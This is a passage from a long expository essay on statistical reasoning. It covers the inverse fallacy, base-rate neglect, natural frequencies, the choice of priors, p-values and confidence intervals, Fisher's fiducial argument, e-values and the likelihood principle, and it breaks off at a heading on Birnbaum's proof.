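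To see how much the swap can matter, suppose that 6 million other men could have left such a sample and there is no further evidence against any of them. On average, two of them would match by chance. The man in the dock would then be one of about three men who match, and the probability that the sample came from someone else would be about two-thirds. Other evidence could make his guilt far more probable than that, but the jury would have to weigh it separately. (Scientists make a similar mistake when they read a p-value, which is a probability calculated on the assumption that a hypothesis is true, as the probability of the hypothesis itself.)

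### Neglect of base rates

A *base rate* is how common something is in the relevant population, such as one in 1,000 for the disease. It often serves as the prior. Many psychologists have attributed errors in backward reasoning to people neglecting base rates.

Tversky and Kahneman describe the classic evidence in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants in an experiment read short personality descriptions and judged whether each person was an engineer or a lawyer. The experimenters told some participants that the descriptions came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. The prior odds of an engineer were therefore 7 to 3 in one condition and 3 to 7 in the other, so the posterior odds for any given description should have differed by a factor of (7/3)², or about 5.44. But participants in the two conditions gave essentially the same answers.

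Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging how closely each description resembled a typical engineer or lawyer. This is plausible for personality sketches, but it is harder to see how resemblance could affect judgments about a positive test for an unnamed disease. Cosmides and Tooby (1996) note that Tversky and Kahneman accepted that resemblance could not explain the Harvard results.

People also pay more attention to some base rates than others. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, a witness identifies the colour of a taxi that was in an accident. When people are told that 85% of the city's taxis are green and 15% are blue, they tend to ignore it. When they are told instead that green taxis cause 85% of the accidents involving taxis, their answers are closer to the correct one. The base rate is the same in both versions, but the second makes it look relevant to the accident.

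Outside word problems, doctors have to supply the base rate themselves, and they may get it wrong. Morgan and colleagues also described realistic patients and asked for the probability of disease before and after a test. One patient was a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. The median estimate of his chance of having a urinary tract infection was 20% before the test and 80% after a positive result. Based on published evidence, the correct figures were at most 1% and 8.3%.

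For this test, practitioners typically increased the odds about ninefold, as the evidence supports, but their final estimate was far too high because their initial estimate was too high. With an exercise test for heart disease, they also overestimated the strength of the result, increasing the odds about 21-fold when the evidence supported a factor of less than three. Morgan and colleagues attribute most of the overestimation across the scenarios to estimates that were too high before the test. The doctors had considered the prior but got it wrong. The error affected treatment decisions, since 71% of them said they would give the man antibiotics after a positive test.

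### Causes and effects

In many problems, reasoning forward also means reasoning from a cause to its effect. A disease causes a positive test, and the type of bag affects which balls come out. Some psychologists think people find this direction more natural and are therefore more confident in their conclusions.

Tversky and Kahneman asked 165 participants whether it was more probable that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. If blue eyes are equally common in both generations, the probabilities are equal, because each is the proportion of mother-daughter pairs in which both have blue eyes, divided by the same base rate. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Causal and diagnostic reasoning*, 75 participants correctly answered that they were equal, 69 thought the probability was higher from mother to daughter, and only 21 thought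 it was higher from daughter to mother.

This was a single question, but Bes, Sloman and colleagues later found a similar pattern in experiments that changed the causal story but kept the statistics the same. People judged an event more probable when the evidence was a cause of the event than when the evidence was an effect of the event.

People can also make mistakes when predicting effects. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2010), in *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that people predicting an effect often overlook its other possible causes. Suppose a patient has depression, which alone would cause lethargy with probability 0.6, and that other causes would independently do so with probability 0.3. The patient avoids lethargy only if neither depression nor the other causes produce it, so the probability of lethargy is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.72, whereas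 someone who thinks only about depression would say 0.6.

In their first experiment, 265 mental health practitioners read about a patient. Some predicted a symptom from a diagnosis, and the others judged the diagnosis from the symptom. The next day they answered again, this time on the understanding that no other cause was present. Ruling out other causes should make the symptom less probable but the diagnosis more probable. Two further experiments, with 75 and 63 students at Brown University, used questions about everyday goals and about traits or conditions passed from one thing to another. These are the average judgments:

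| | Prediction, other causes possible | Prediction, other causes ruled out | Diagnosis, other causes possible | Diagnosis, other causes ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners (scale of 1 to 10) | 6.9 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Students, goals (0 to 100) | 59.2 | 58.8 | 54.7 | 83.3 |
| Students, transmission (0 to 100) | 74.7 | 75.8 | 69.3 | 93.9 |

Ruling out other causes barely changed people's predictions but clearly raised their diagnostic judgments. People seem to have considered other causes when reasoning from effect to cause but overlooked them when reasoning from cause to effect. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that we predict by imagining how one cause would work, but diagnose by comparing possible explanations.

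This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people answer 95% in the Harvard problem because they forget that a healthy person can also test positive. Perhaps people think of other explanations more readily when they can draw on their own knowledge than when the alternative is just an error rate in a word problem. Either way, there is better evidence that neglecting alternative causes explains bad predictions than that it explains the inverse fallacy.

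### Percentages and counts

How a problem presents its numbers also affects how many people solve it. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that researchers should consider the format of the information before concluding that people are unable to reason in a Bayesian way. They recommended *natural frequencies*, which are counts obtained by dividing one population into smaller and smaller groups.

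*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* presents a breast cancer screening problem using counts. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer. Of these 100, 80 test positive, as do 950 of the 9,900 women without cancer. So 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive have cancer, or 7.8%. The counts already include the base rate, so readers don't need to multiply by it. With percentages, they must first work out what 80% and 9.6% mean for two groups of very different sizes.

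Cosmides and Tooby tried this approach on the Harvard problem, with 25 Stanford students in each condition. Only 12% solved the original version. When the researchers gave the information as counts and asked how many of the people who tested positive would have the disease, 56% were right. The share rose to 76% when students first had to work out the number of people in each group.

The new wording also explained what a false positive was and stated that the test caught every case, so clearer instructions may explain some of the improvement. But in later experiments, a clearer percentage version did not raise performance to the same level. The most important changes were giving the information as counts and asking for a count as the answer.

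Some students instead used only the base rate. In the version that 56% solved, another 28% answered one in 1,000. Cosmides and Tooby suspect that they misread the question as asking how many people both test positive and have the disease. This mistake differs from swapping the two conditional probabilities, and it shows that people do not always underweight base rates.

Cosmides and Tooby proposed that the mind evolved mechanisms for handling counts because our ancestors could observe that five of their last 20 hunts had succeeded, but not that today's hunt had a 25% chance of success. Many other researchers prefer a simpler explanation, reviewed by Johnson and Tubau in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (2015), that natural frequencies make it clear which groups contain which. Counts without this structure are not much better than percentages, which is evidence against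 the idea that counts are enough by themselves. The simpler explanation also does not depend on claims about how the mind evolved.

In early work, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage raised the success rate across a range of problems from 16% with probabilities to nearly 50% with natural frequencies, according to Johnson and Tubau. Physicians answered 46% of diagnostic problems correctly when Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) presented the problems in the frequency format.

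Later research found much lower success rates. In *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, McDowell and Jacobs (2016) used a meta-analysis to reconcile twenty years of studies. They found average success rates of 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). Natural frequencies helped, but about three-quarters of people still got the answer wrong. *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* reports a similar improvement, from almost nobody with percentages to almost 30% with natural frequencies. Yet people rated the two formats about equally useful, so they may not notice when percentages have misled them.

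Some difficulty remains because people do not always use the counts. Weber and colleagues found that many participants converted them back into probabilities, which made the calculation harder. The researchers suggest that people may be sticking to a method they already know. Skill with numbers also matters, since among 342 college students the frequency format helped mainly those who scored high in numeracy.

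In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) call natural frequencies the gold standard for interpreting one test but think they may be less suitable for several tests in a row. Their preregistered trial, with 167 medical students and 162 psychology students, compared natural frequencies with odds. In the Harvard problem, each positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 20, so two positives raise them from 1:999 to 400:999, a probability of about 29%, if the test's errors are independent. If something about a healthy patient tends to trigger the test every time, the second positive is much weaker evidence.

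## Can data yield conclusions about a model without a prior?

In the medical test problems, somebody had counted how many people have the disease, and the mistake was to ignore that count. Many scientific questions have no such count. For example, an astronomer who wants to know a planet's mass has no collection of similar planets from which this one was picked at random. Since the 1850s, critics of inverse probability have argued that a prior in such cases is an invention, and some have tried to do without one.

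### What does it mean to have no opinion?

The usual practice in the nineteenth century was to treat every value of an unknown quantity as equally probable, but the result depends on the scale used to measure the quantity. Suppose we know nothing about the chance x that an event will happen, so we spread our probability evenly between 0 and 1. Then the probability that x is above 1/2 is 1/2. Someone else who knows just as little considers the chance of the event happening twice in a row, which is x², and spreads the probability evenly over that instead. Since x is above 1/2 whenever x² is above 1/4, this person gives a probability of 3/4 that x is above 1/2.

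An even spread of probability over x is uneven over the odds, with half of the probability on odds below 1, a sixth on odds between 1 and 2, and a twelfth on odds between 2 and 3. We can't spread probability evenly over the odds either, because they run from zero to infinity and no constant amount per unit adds up to one over that range.

Fisher (1922), in *Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, made the same point with an angle θ, defined by sin θ = 2x − 1. He remarked that θ measures the chance just as well as x does, and for some purposes better. These are the results of an even spread on three of the scales:

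| Even spread over | Prior probability that x is above 0.9 | Probability of success next time, after 4 in 5 | The same, after 700 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance x | 0.10 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Its square x² | 0.19 | 0.750 | 0.700 |
| Fisher's angle θ | 0.20 | 0.750 | 0.700 |

The English mathematician George Boole had objected in 1854 both to the uniform prior as an expression of ignorance and to Laplace's rule of succession, according to *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers* (2013). One of his arguments concerned an urn with a very large number of balls. If every proportion of red balls is equally probable, then four reds in five draws give the next ball a 5/7 chance of being red. But we could express ignorance equally well by treating every way of colouring the individual balls as equally probable. The drawn balls then give no information about the others, so the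 chance stays at 1/2 whatever we draw.

John Venn, who defended the frequency view of probability in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), attacked the rule of succession with three examples: it has rained three days running, a man's hens have died all three times he gave them strychnine, and people have come to help all three times someone raised a false fire alarm. The rule gives each a probability of 4/5 of happening again, though nobody would judge them equally likely. As Robert (2010) recounts in *Reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes later criticized the rule for giving a probability of 1/3 to any event that has failed to happen on its only opportunity, however complicated the event is.

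Fisher added that a flat prior depends on how finely we divide the hypotheses. With one bag of each type, the prior for bag A is 1/2, and drawing four reds in five draws raises it to 0.927. Suppose that bags of type A may have a blue or a green lining. If we treat "A with blue", "A with green" and "B" as equally probable, the prior for A becomes 2/3 and the posterior 0.962, although the lining has no effect on the draws.

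Fisher also had a personal grievance. As Zabell (1992), in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument*, explains, colleagues of Karl Pearson reanalysed a method of Fisher's with a prior they thought better. Fisher protested that it turned an observed correlation of 0.600 into a reported 0.462, a mere 0.002 above the value they had assumed to be most probable. By 1925 he was writing that inverse probability "is founded upon an error, and must be wholly rejected", though *What Did Fisher Mean by An Estimate?* (2008) points out that he accepted priors based on real knowledge of how the unknown quantity arose. Fisher (1930), in *Inverse Probability*, even denied that a calculation with a known prior was inverse at all. (It was this calculation that he called "a perfectly direct argument", and not the fiducial argument in the same paper.)

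### Three defences

The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys looked for a rule that would give the same answer on every scale. He made the prior proportional to the square root of the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the forward probabilities change as the parameter changes. A change of scale multiplies the prior density and the square root of the information by the same factor, so two analysts who apply the rule on different scales reach the same posterior. For an unknown chance x, the rule gives a prior proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)). This prior is spread evenly over Fisher's angle θ, which Fisher had introduced to show that the choice of scale was arbitrary.

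Jeffreys's rule resolves the objection about scales, but so do other rules, and it makes the prior depend on the planned experiment. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, notes that Jeffreys priors have excellent properties in large samples, but that statisticians still disagree about which default priors are right, if any are.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage treated a prior as a description of what a particular person believes, and stopped looking for one that expresses ignorance. On this view, the even spreads over x and over x² are two different opinions. A person's beliefs only have to be coherent. Suppose someone rates bag A and bag B at 0.6 each, and will therefore pay 60 pence for a ticket that returns £1 if the bag is A, and another 60 pence for a similar ticket on B. The two tickets cost £1.20 and exactly one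 pays, so this person loses 20 pence whichever bag it is. Degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability avoid such certain losses. Savage reached a similar conclusion in 1954 from rules for consistent choice between actions.

De Finetti also offered a way to avoid one of Keynes's objections. Keynes argued that if a probability is unknown, then the probability of its having a given value is unknown too, and so on. De Finetti considered a person who thinks the order of successes and failures is irrelevant, so that all sequences of the same length with the same number of successes are equally probable. He proved that if this holds for a sequence that could continue forever, the person's probabilities are the same as if there were a fixed chance of success with a prior over its values. We can then treat the "unknown chance" as a mathematical convenience.

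I find nothing in coherence, however, that would stop someone from giving bag A a prior of 0.999 because of a dream.

Robert offers a more modest defence. He thinks the argument over flat priors has lost its appeal because statisticians now treat priors as reference tools for handling data, no longer as statements of the truth.

The most practical defence is that enough data make the choice of prior unimportant, as we saw with Laplace's large samples. The same holds for the bags. Each red ball multiplies the odds on bag A by 7/3, and each white ball multiplies them by 3/7. If 14 of 20 balls are red, the combined factor is (7/3)⁸, or about 879. Someone who began with a probability of 0.1 for bag A ends with 0.990, and someone who began with 0.9 ends with 0.9999. The exception is a prior of zero, since no factor can raise odds of zero.

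### When more data cannot help

Data can outweigh the prior only if the models make different predictions. A model is *identifiable* if different values of its parameters give different probabilities to what we can observe. If two models give the same probabilities, their likelihood ratio is 1 for every possible result, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds however much data we collect.

This can happen with the bags if the person recording the colours makes mistakes. If 70% of the balls are red and the recorder misreads one in twenty, the chance of recording a red is 0.68. If 80% of the balls are red and the recorder misreads one in five, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, which is also 0.68. A million draws would let us estimate this chance precisely. But someone who thought the first explanation three times as probable as the second would still think so afterwards, and someone with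 the opposite opinion would not change their mind either.

Delatte (2025), in *The Role of Unobservables in Statistics and Econometrics*, argues that this problem affects many explanatory models in science. We can learn from data at most how the observable quantities are distributed, and any conclusion about unobservable ones rests partly on assumptions that we can't test with those data. One of his examples is the effect of a treatment on an individual, because we never see the same patient both treated and untreated. If half of each group in a large randomised trial recovers, the treatment may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill without it and prevent everyone else from recovering. Both models predict a recovery rate of 50% in each group.

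Dropping the prior does not solve this, since no method based on forward probabilities can distinguish two explanations that both give 0.68. A different experiment might. If a recorder with independent errors reads every ball twice, the two readings will disagree for 9.5% of balls under the first explanation and 32% under the second.

### What p-values and confidence intervals guarantee

A *p-value* is the probability, assuming some hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The analyst has to say what counts as extreme. To test the hypothesis that the bag is B, we can count more reds as more extreme. After four reds in five, the p-value is the probability of four or five reds from bag B, which is 0.0284 + 0.0024, or about 0.031.

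If the hypothesis is true, the probability of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 0.05. So if we reject bag B whenever the p-value is that small, then over repeated use we will wrongly reject it in at most 5% of the cases where the bag is B (in this example, 3.1%). This calculation needs no prior, and it is correct however the bag was chosen.

The p-value does not measure how often our rejections are wrong. In 10,000 repetitions with the shelf of ten bags, we would reject bag B about 277 times when the bag was B and 528 times when it was A, so about 34% of the rejections would be mistakes. After exactly four reds, the probability of bag B is 0.415, more than thirteen times the p-value.

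A *confidence interval* has a similar guarantee. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, define a 95% confidence interval as one produced by a procedure whose intervals have a 95% probability of containing the true value in repeated sampling, whatever that value is. We can build one from tests by keeping every value that the data do not reject. For the bags, this gives a set instead of an interval. Four or five reds leave only A in the set, none or one leaves only B, and two or three leave both. The set contains the true bag 96.9% of the time, whichever bag that is.

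Like the 0.669 in the discussion of Bernoulli's theorem, that figure need not apply to a particular result. After two or three reds, the set includes both possibilities, so it is certain to contain the actual bag. After four reds from the shelf of ten, the probability that it contains the bag is only 0.585.

Jerzy Neyman, the Polish statistician who developed the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, asked whether, once we have the sample, the true value has a 95% probability of lying between the calculated limits. He replied that the answer is "obviously in the negative". He recommended that we behave as if the value were in the interval, because we will rarely be wrong if we always do so.

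Morey and colleagues use a deliberately silly procedure to show how little the guarantee requires. The procedure takes two measurements of an unknown value. If the first is larger, it returns the interval from minus infinity to infinity. Otherwise, it returns an empty interval. This is a valid 50% confidence procedure, but nobody would have 50% confidence in either interval. Neyman therefore also wanted intervals to exclude false values as often as possible.

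### Two observations and an unknown centre

A less artificial example has troubled statisticians since the 1930s. Two independent observations are each equally likely to fall anywhere within 1/2 of an unknown centre. Each is as likely to fall below the centre as above it, so they fall on opposite sides half the time. This makes the interval between them a 50% confidence interval for the centre.

Suppose the observations are 3.0 and 3.8. Two observations on the same side of the centre can't be more than 1/2 apart, so these must be on opposite sides, and the interval between them is certain to contain the centre. Now suppose they are 3.2 and 3.3. The centre has to be within 1/2 of both, so it is between 2.8 and 3.7. With a flat prior, it is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The range is 0.9 wide and the interval between the observations is 0.1 wide, so the probability that the interval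 contains the centre is 1/9, or about 11%.

In general, if the gap between the observations is d, the probability is d/(1 − d) when d is at most 1/2, and 1 when d is larger:

| Gap between the observations | Probability that the interval contains the centre |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Above 0.50 | 1 |

These probabilities average to 50% over all possible gaps. But once we have seen the gap, 50% is wrong for nearly every pair of observations.

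Morey and colleagues use the example of a lost submarine 10 metres long. Two bubbles rise from random points along its length, and rescuers have one attempt to drop a line to the hatch in the middle. When the bubbles are half a metre apart, the interval between them has about a 5% chance of containing the hatch.

Frequentists reply by conditioning on the gap. The gap is an *ancillary statistic* because its distribution is the same wherever the centre is. By itself it gives no information about where the centre is, but it determines how precisely we can locate the centre from this pair of observations. So we should compare our pair only with other pairs that have the same gap. Among pairs with a gap of 0.1, the interval contains the centre 11% of the time, a long-run frequency that requires no prior.

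We can then design an interval with the right coverage for every gap d. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) gives the 68% version, which extends 0.34 × (1 − d) on each side of the midpoint. The 50% version extends 0.25 × (1 − d) on each side, so it runs from 3.025 to 3.475 for observations of 3.2 and 3.3, and from 3.35 to 3.45 for 3.0 and 3.8. The interval is now narrow when the observations are informative. A flat prior gives exactly the same intervals. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes such agreement as typical for parameters that shift or stretch a distribution.

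This seems to me a good reply, but it has a cost.

The interval between the observations, trimmed to remove impossible locations, is better than the conditional interval by Neyman's criterion. It excludes false values more often than any other 50% procedure that Morey and colleagues compare. Its average length is 0.25, against 0.33 for the conditional interval, but it has only an 11% chance of containing the centre when the observations are 0.1 apart.

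Almudevar (2026), in *Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem*, thinks the choice depends on what the interval is for. If the rescuers will search the whole interval and want the shortest average search that succeeds half the time, they should search every possible location when the gap between the bubbles is above 0.29 and not search at all when it is smaller. This lowers the average length to 0.24. Almudevar calls the result surprising but arguably reasonable. It would still be hard to explain to a crew whose bubbles came up close together, because no one would search for them.

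Conditioning can also be ambiguous. *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* (2021) gives an example with two ancillary statistics, in which the probability that the best estimate is correct depends on which one the analyst uses.

### The fiducial argument

Fisher wanted a probability for the parameter itself. His 1930 argument can be illustrated with a thermometer whose errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of one degree. Before we take a reading, the error has a 95% probability of being within 1.96 degrees of zero, whatever the true temperature. If the reading is 10, the temperature is 10 minus the error. Fisher still treated the error as random, with the same distribution as before the reading, so the temperature also has a probability distribution, with a 95% probability of being between 8.04 and 11.96. Savage described this as an attempt to "make the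 Bayesian omelet without breaking the Bayesian eggs", meaning to get a probability distribution for the parameter without assuming a prior.

Dawid (2020), in *Fiducial inference then and now*, identifies the crucial step as Fisher's assumption that the error is independent of the reading. In probability theory, the error is independent of the true temperature, but it does not follow that it is also independent of the reading. For example, if we already knew that the temperature was almost certainly below 9, a reading of 10 would be evidence of a positive error.

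Fisher's example was a correlation of 0.99 calculated from four pairs of measurements. If the true correlation were 0.765, a result that high would occur only 5% of the time, so he gave the true correlation a 5% probability of being below 0.765. In 1930 he explained the 5% as the share of all samples in which the true value is below the limit calculated this way. He accepted that among samples with a correlation of exactly 0.99 the share might be 10%, depending on the prior.

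Zabell observes that, on that reading, the fiducial argument was almost the same as Neyman's confidence intervals. Error Statistics' *Can't Take the Fiducial Out of Fisher* (2022) traces Neyman's emphasis on long-run performance to his efforts to make sense of fiducial intervals without contradictions.

The argument failed when Fisher treated the result as an ordinary probability distribution. Suppose we want the square of the temperature. From the fiducial distribution we can calculate a lower limit that the square exceeds with 95% probability, and this limit is always greater than zero. If the true temperature is zero, the limit is wrong every time instead of 5% of the time. In 1936 the statistician Maurice Bartlett found a similar mismatch in Fisher's method for comparing the means of two populations with different, unknown variances. Fisher replied that repeated samples from the same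 population were irrelevant, although he had based his original argument on them.

In 1956 Fisher tried a new criterion, that a probability is valid if nobody can pick out a *recognizable subset* of cases in which it would be different, as we can with the gap in the uniform example. Robert Buehler and Alan Feddersen showed in 1963 that his standard method for the mean of a normal distribution fails this test, though he had believed it passed. Dennis Lindley proved in 1958 that, for a single parameter, a fiducial distribution matches a Bayesian posterior only when the parameter just shifts the distribution, if necessary after transforming the variables, and the prior is flat.

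Some statisticians still see merit in Fisher's idea. Hampel (2003), in *The proper fiducial argument*, defends the first version as a link between probability as frequency and probability as knowledge, and Dawid reports a recent revival of interest. Martin argues that the mistake was to demand ordinary probabilities. He relies on a 2019 theorem about *false confidence*, which shows that any method that turns data into a continuous probability distribution for a parameter will give certain false hypotheses high probability most of the time. With the thermometer, the hypothesis that the temperature differs from zero by more than 0.05 degrees gets a probability of at least 96% whatever the reading, even when the temperature is exactly zero. A Bayesian can reply that anyone who thinks the temperature might be exactly zero should have given that value some prior probability. Martin instead replaces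 the single probability with upper and lower limits, which he can calibrate without a prior.

### Likelihood and severity

A more modest approach is to report only the likelihood ratio. Fisher thought that likelihood was a measure of rational belief in its own right, suited to reasoning from a sample to a population. Later statisticians, including A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall, used the ratio to measure evidence. Four reds in five draws favour bag A over bag B by 12.7 to 1, whatever the prior.

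The likelihood ratio compares two specific models, but many hypotheses are less specific. "The bag is not B" gives no definite probability to four reds until we say how probable each alternative is, which requires something very like a prior. Fisher compared the likelihood of "A or B" to "the stature of Jackson or Johnson", which we don't know until we know which is meant. We can also easily invent a model that gives the data a higher probability than any sensible model does. If someone rigged the draws to produce exactly the sequence of colours we saw, that sequence had a probability of 1, about 14 times its probability from bag A. The likelihood ratio therefore favours rigging, and we need a prior to explain why we don't believe the draws were rigged.

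The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe* test, one that would probably have exposed the claim's faults if it had any. She measures severity by how probable a result less favourable to the claim would have been if the claim were false.

Suppose an average has a standard error of 1 and comes out at 2. If the true mean were 0, the average would have been lower than 2 with probability 0.977, so the claim that the mean is above 0 has passed a severe test. The same calculation gives a severity of 0.841 for the claim that the mean is above 1, and only 0.159 for the claim that it is above 3. Checking the severity of each claim guards against the common mistake of rejecting a mean of zero and then announcing a large effect.

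With a flat prior, 0.977, 0.841 and 0.159 are also the posterior probabilities of the three claims. The two approaches give different numbers when there is real prior information. After four reds, the claim that the bag is A has a severity of 0.969, because bag B would have given fewer than four reds with that probability. With the prior from the shelf of ten bags, the probability that the bag is A is 0.585. Mayo answers such examples by saying that how well we have tested a claim is a different question from how often claims of that kind are true. This distinction is fair, but someone who has to bet on this bag should use 0.585.

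### Betting against a hypothesis

Shafer proposes teaching statistical testing as betting. To test a hypothesis, we stake £1 on a bet against it, at prices that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If we win a lot of money, either we were lucky or the hypothesis is wrong. The amount we end up with is an *e-value*. Formally, an e-value is any non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

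To test bag B with bag A in mind, we can use the likelihood ratio as the payoff:

| Reds in five draws | Probability if the bag is B | Payoff on a £1 stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.168 | £0.01 |
| 1 | 0.360 | £0.08 |
| 2 | 0.309 | £0.43 |
| 3 | 0.132 | £2.33 |
| 4 | 0.028 | £12.70 |
| 5 | 0.002 | £69.16 |

If the bag is B, the average payoff, weighted by probability, is exactly £1, so the bet is fair. The probability of turning £1 into £20 or more is then at most 1/20, since otherwise the average would be above £1. Four reds give an e-value of 12.7, which falls short of 20, although the p-value of 0.031 is below the usual 5% threshold. E-values are generally more cautious than p-values.

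In return, we can keep betting, staking all our winnings on each new draw. A red multiplies our money by 7/3 and a white by 3/7. The mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that, if the hypothesis is true, the probability of *ever* reaching 20 times the original stake is still at most 1/20, so we don't have to fix the number of draws in advance. If the bag is really A, our money typically grows by about 40% per draw and reaches £20 after about nine draws. In *Safe Testing* (2024), Peter Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen use this growth rate to choose the best bet for more complicated hypotheses.

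Priors are used here too, but they cause less trouble. If we don't know which proportion of reds to bet on, we can divide the stake evenly among all of them, as Bayes did with his table. Each number of reds then has an overall probability of 1/6, and four reds pay 1/6 divided by 0.028, or £5.88. Dividing the stake badly would make us slower to reject a false hypothesis, but it can't raise the 1/20 limit on false alarms, because that limit depends only on the forward probabilities from bag B.

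Researchers can still report selectively when they test by betting. Shafer found that people were already searching for significant results in nineteenth-century France, long before anyone used the term "p-value", and he doubts that new terminology will cure the habit. But the money makes the problem easy to see. Suppose a researcher places twenty £1 bets, gets back £20 from one and loses the other nineteen. The researcher can publish the win alone, even though the twenty bets together only broke even.

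## Which outcomes that did not happen still matter?

To find the p-value of 0.031 for bag B, we added the probability of drawing five reds to the probability of drawing four, although nobody drew five. For the posterior, we used only the probabilities of drawing four. Forward reasoning gives a probability to every outcome we might observe, and statisticians disagree about how many of those probabilities are still relevant after we observe one outcome.

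### Nine heads and three tails

*The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) gives an example in which whether a result is significant depends on which side of this disagreement we take. Someone tosses a coin and gets nine heads and three tails, with a tail on the last toss. We suspect the coin favours heads and want to test the hypothesis that it is fair.

If the plan was to toss the coin 12 times, the p-value is the probability of nine or more heads in 12 tosses of a fair coin, which is 299/4,096, or 0.073. If the plan was instead to keep tossing until the third tail, the p-value is the probability of at least nine heads before that tail. This happens when the first 11 tosses include at most two tails, which has probability 67/2,048, or 0.033. At the usual 5% threshold, we can reject fairness under the second plan but not under the first.

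| If the coin is fair | Twelve tosses planned | Tossing until the third tail |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of exactly nine heads | 0.0537 | 0.0134 |
| Probability of ten or more heads | 0.0193 | 0.0193 |
| p-value | 0.0730 | 0.0327 |

Results with ten or more heads have the same total probability under both plans, so the whole difference comes from results with nine heads and three tails. Nine heads and three tails can be arranged in 220 ways, but only 55 of them end with a tail. The other 165 are impossible under the second plan, because the third tail would have ended the tossing sooner. Our conclusion about the coin therefore depends on whether we count those 165 sequences, even though none of them happened.

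The posterior does not depend on outcomes that did not happen. A coin with chance θ of heads lands heads 9 times and tails 3 times. The likelihood is 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³ if the plan was to toss 12 times, and 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³ if the plan was to toss until the third tail. The constants 220 and 55 cancel in Bayes' theorem, so the same prior gives the same posterior under both plans. With a uniform prior, the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.954.

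### The likelihood principle

The *likelihood principle* generalises this. It holds that if two results have proportional likelihoods for every value of a parameter, they are equivalent evidence about that parameter, even if they come from different experiments. Anyone who chooses a prior without regard to the experiment and then applies Bayes' theorem follows the principle automatically. According to Berger and Wolpert, Savage said that he came to take Bayesian statistics seriously only through recognising the likelihood principle.

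Some Bayesians violate the likelihood principle by using Jeffreys's rule, which bases the prior on the forward probabilities and so gives different priors for the two coin-tossing plans. After nine heads and three tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.731 if the plan was to toss 12 times and 0.760 if the plan was to toss until the third tail.

The likelihood principle applies to conclusions drawn from a result, not to the choice of an experiment. Berger and Wolpert describe two experiments for deciding between two hypotheses, each with the same three possible results. In the first, the natural test is wrong 10% of the time under one hypothesis and 9% under the other. In the second, those error rates are 74% and 2.6%. Most people would rather run the first. But each result has the same likelihood ratio in both experiments, so under the principle, once we have a result, which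 experiment produced it makes no difference to our conclusions.

### Birnbaum's argument

Most frequentists would reject the likelihood principle as a starting point, because it leaves no role for p-values or confidence levels as measures of evidence. But in 1962 the American statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two other principles that many frequentists already accepted.

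A statistic is *sufficient* if, once we know its value, the probabilities of the remaining details do not depend on the parameter. In 12 planned tosses of a coin, the number of heads is sufficient. Given nine heads, each of the 220 possible orders has a probability of 1/220, whatever the coin's chance of heads. According to the *sufficiency principle*, two results of an experiment are equivalent evidence if they give the same value of a sufficient statistic.

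The other is the *conditionality principle*, which the English statistician David Cox had motivated in 1958 with an example in which a fair coin toss decides which of two measuring instruments to use. *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (Mayo, 2014) describes a version in which one instrument's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the other's have a standard deviation of 1,000.

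Suppose the coin selects the poor instrument and we get a reading of 1,400. If the true value is zero, this instrument gives a reading at least that high with probability 0.081, while the good instrument would practically never do so. Averaging over both instruments lowers the p-value to 0.040, which makes the evidence against zero look stronger because of an instrument we did not use. Cox thought the unused instrument was irrelevant. In Birnbaum's formulation, when a random device selects the experiment, the result provides the same evidence as if we had simply performed that experiment.

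In Birnbaum's argument, applied to the coin, someone chooses between the two tossing plans at random, with equal probability. Nine heads and three tails could then come from the 12-toss plan, with probability ½ × 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³, or from the third-tail plan, with probability ½ × 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³. Given nine heads and three tails, the probability that the 12-toss plan was chosen is 220/275, or 4/5, whatever θ is.

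Knowing which plan produced this result therefore tells us nothing more about θ, so a statistic that leaves out the plan for this result is still sufficient. By the sufficiency principle, nine heads and three tails from one plan are equivalent evidence to nine heads and three tails from the other within the mixed experiment. By the conditionality principle, each is also equivalent to the same result from its own plan used alone. So nine heads and three tails are the same evidence under either plan. The same steps work for any two results with proportional likelihoods.

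### Does the proof work?

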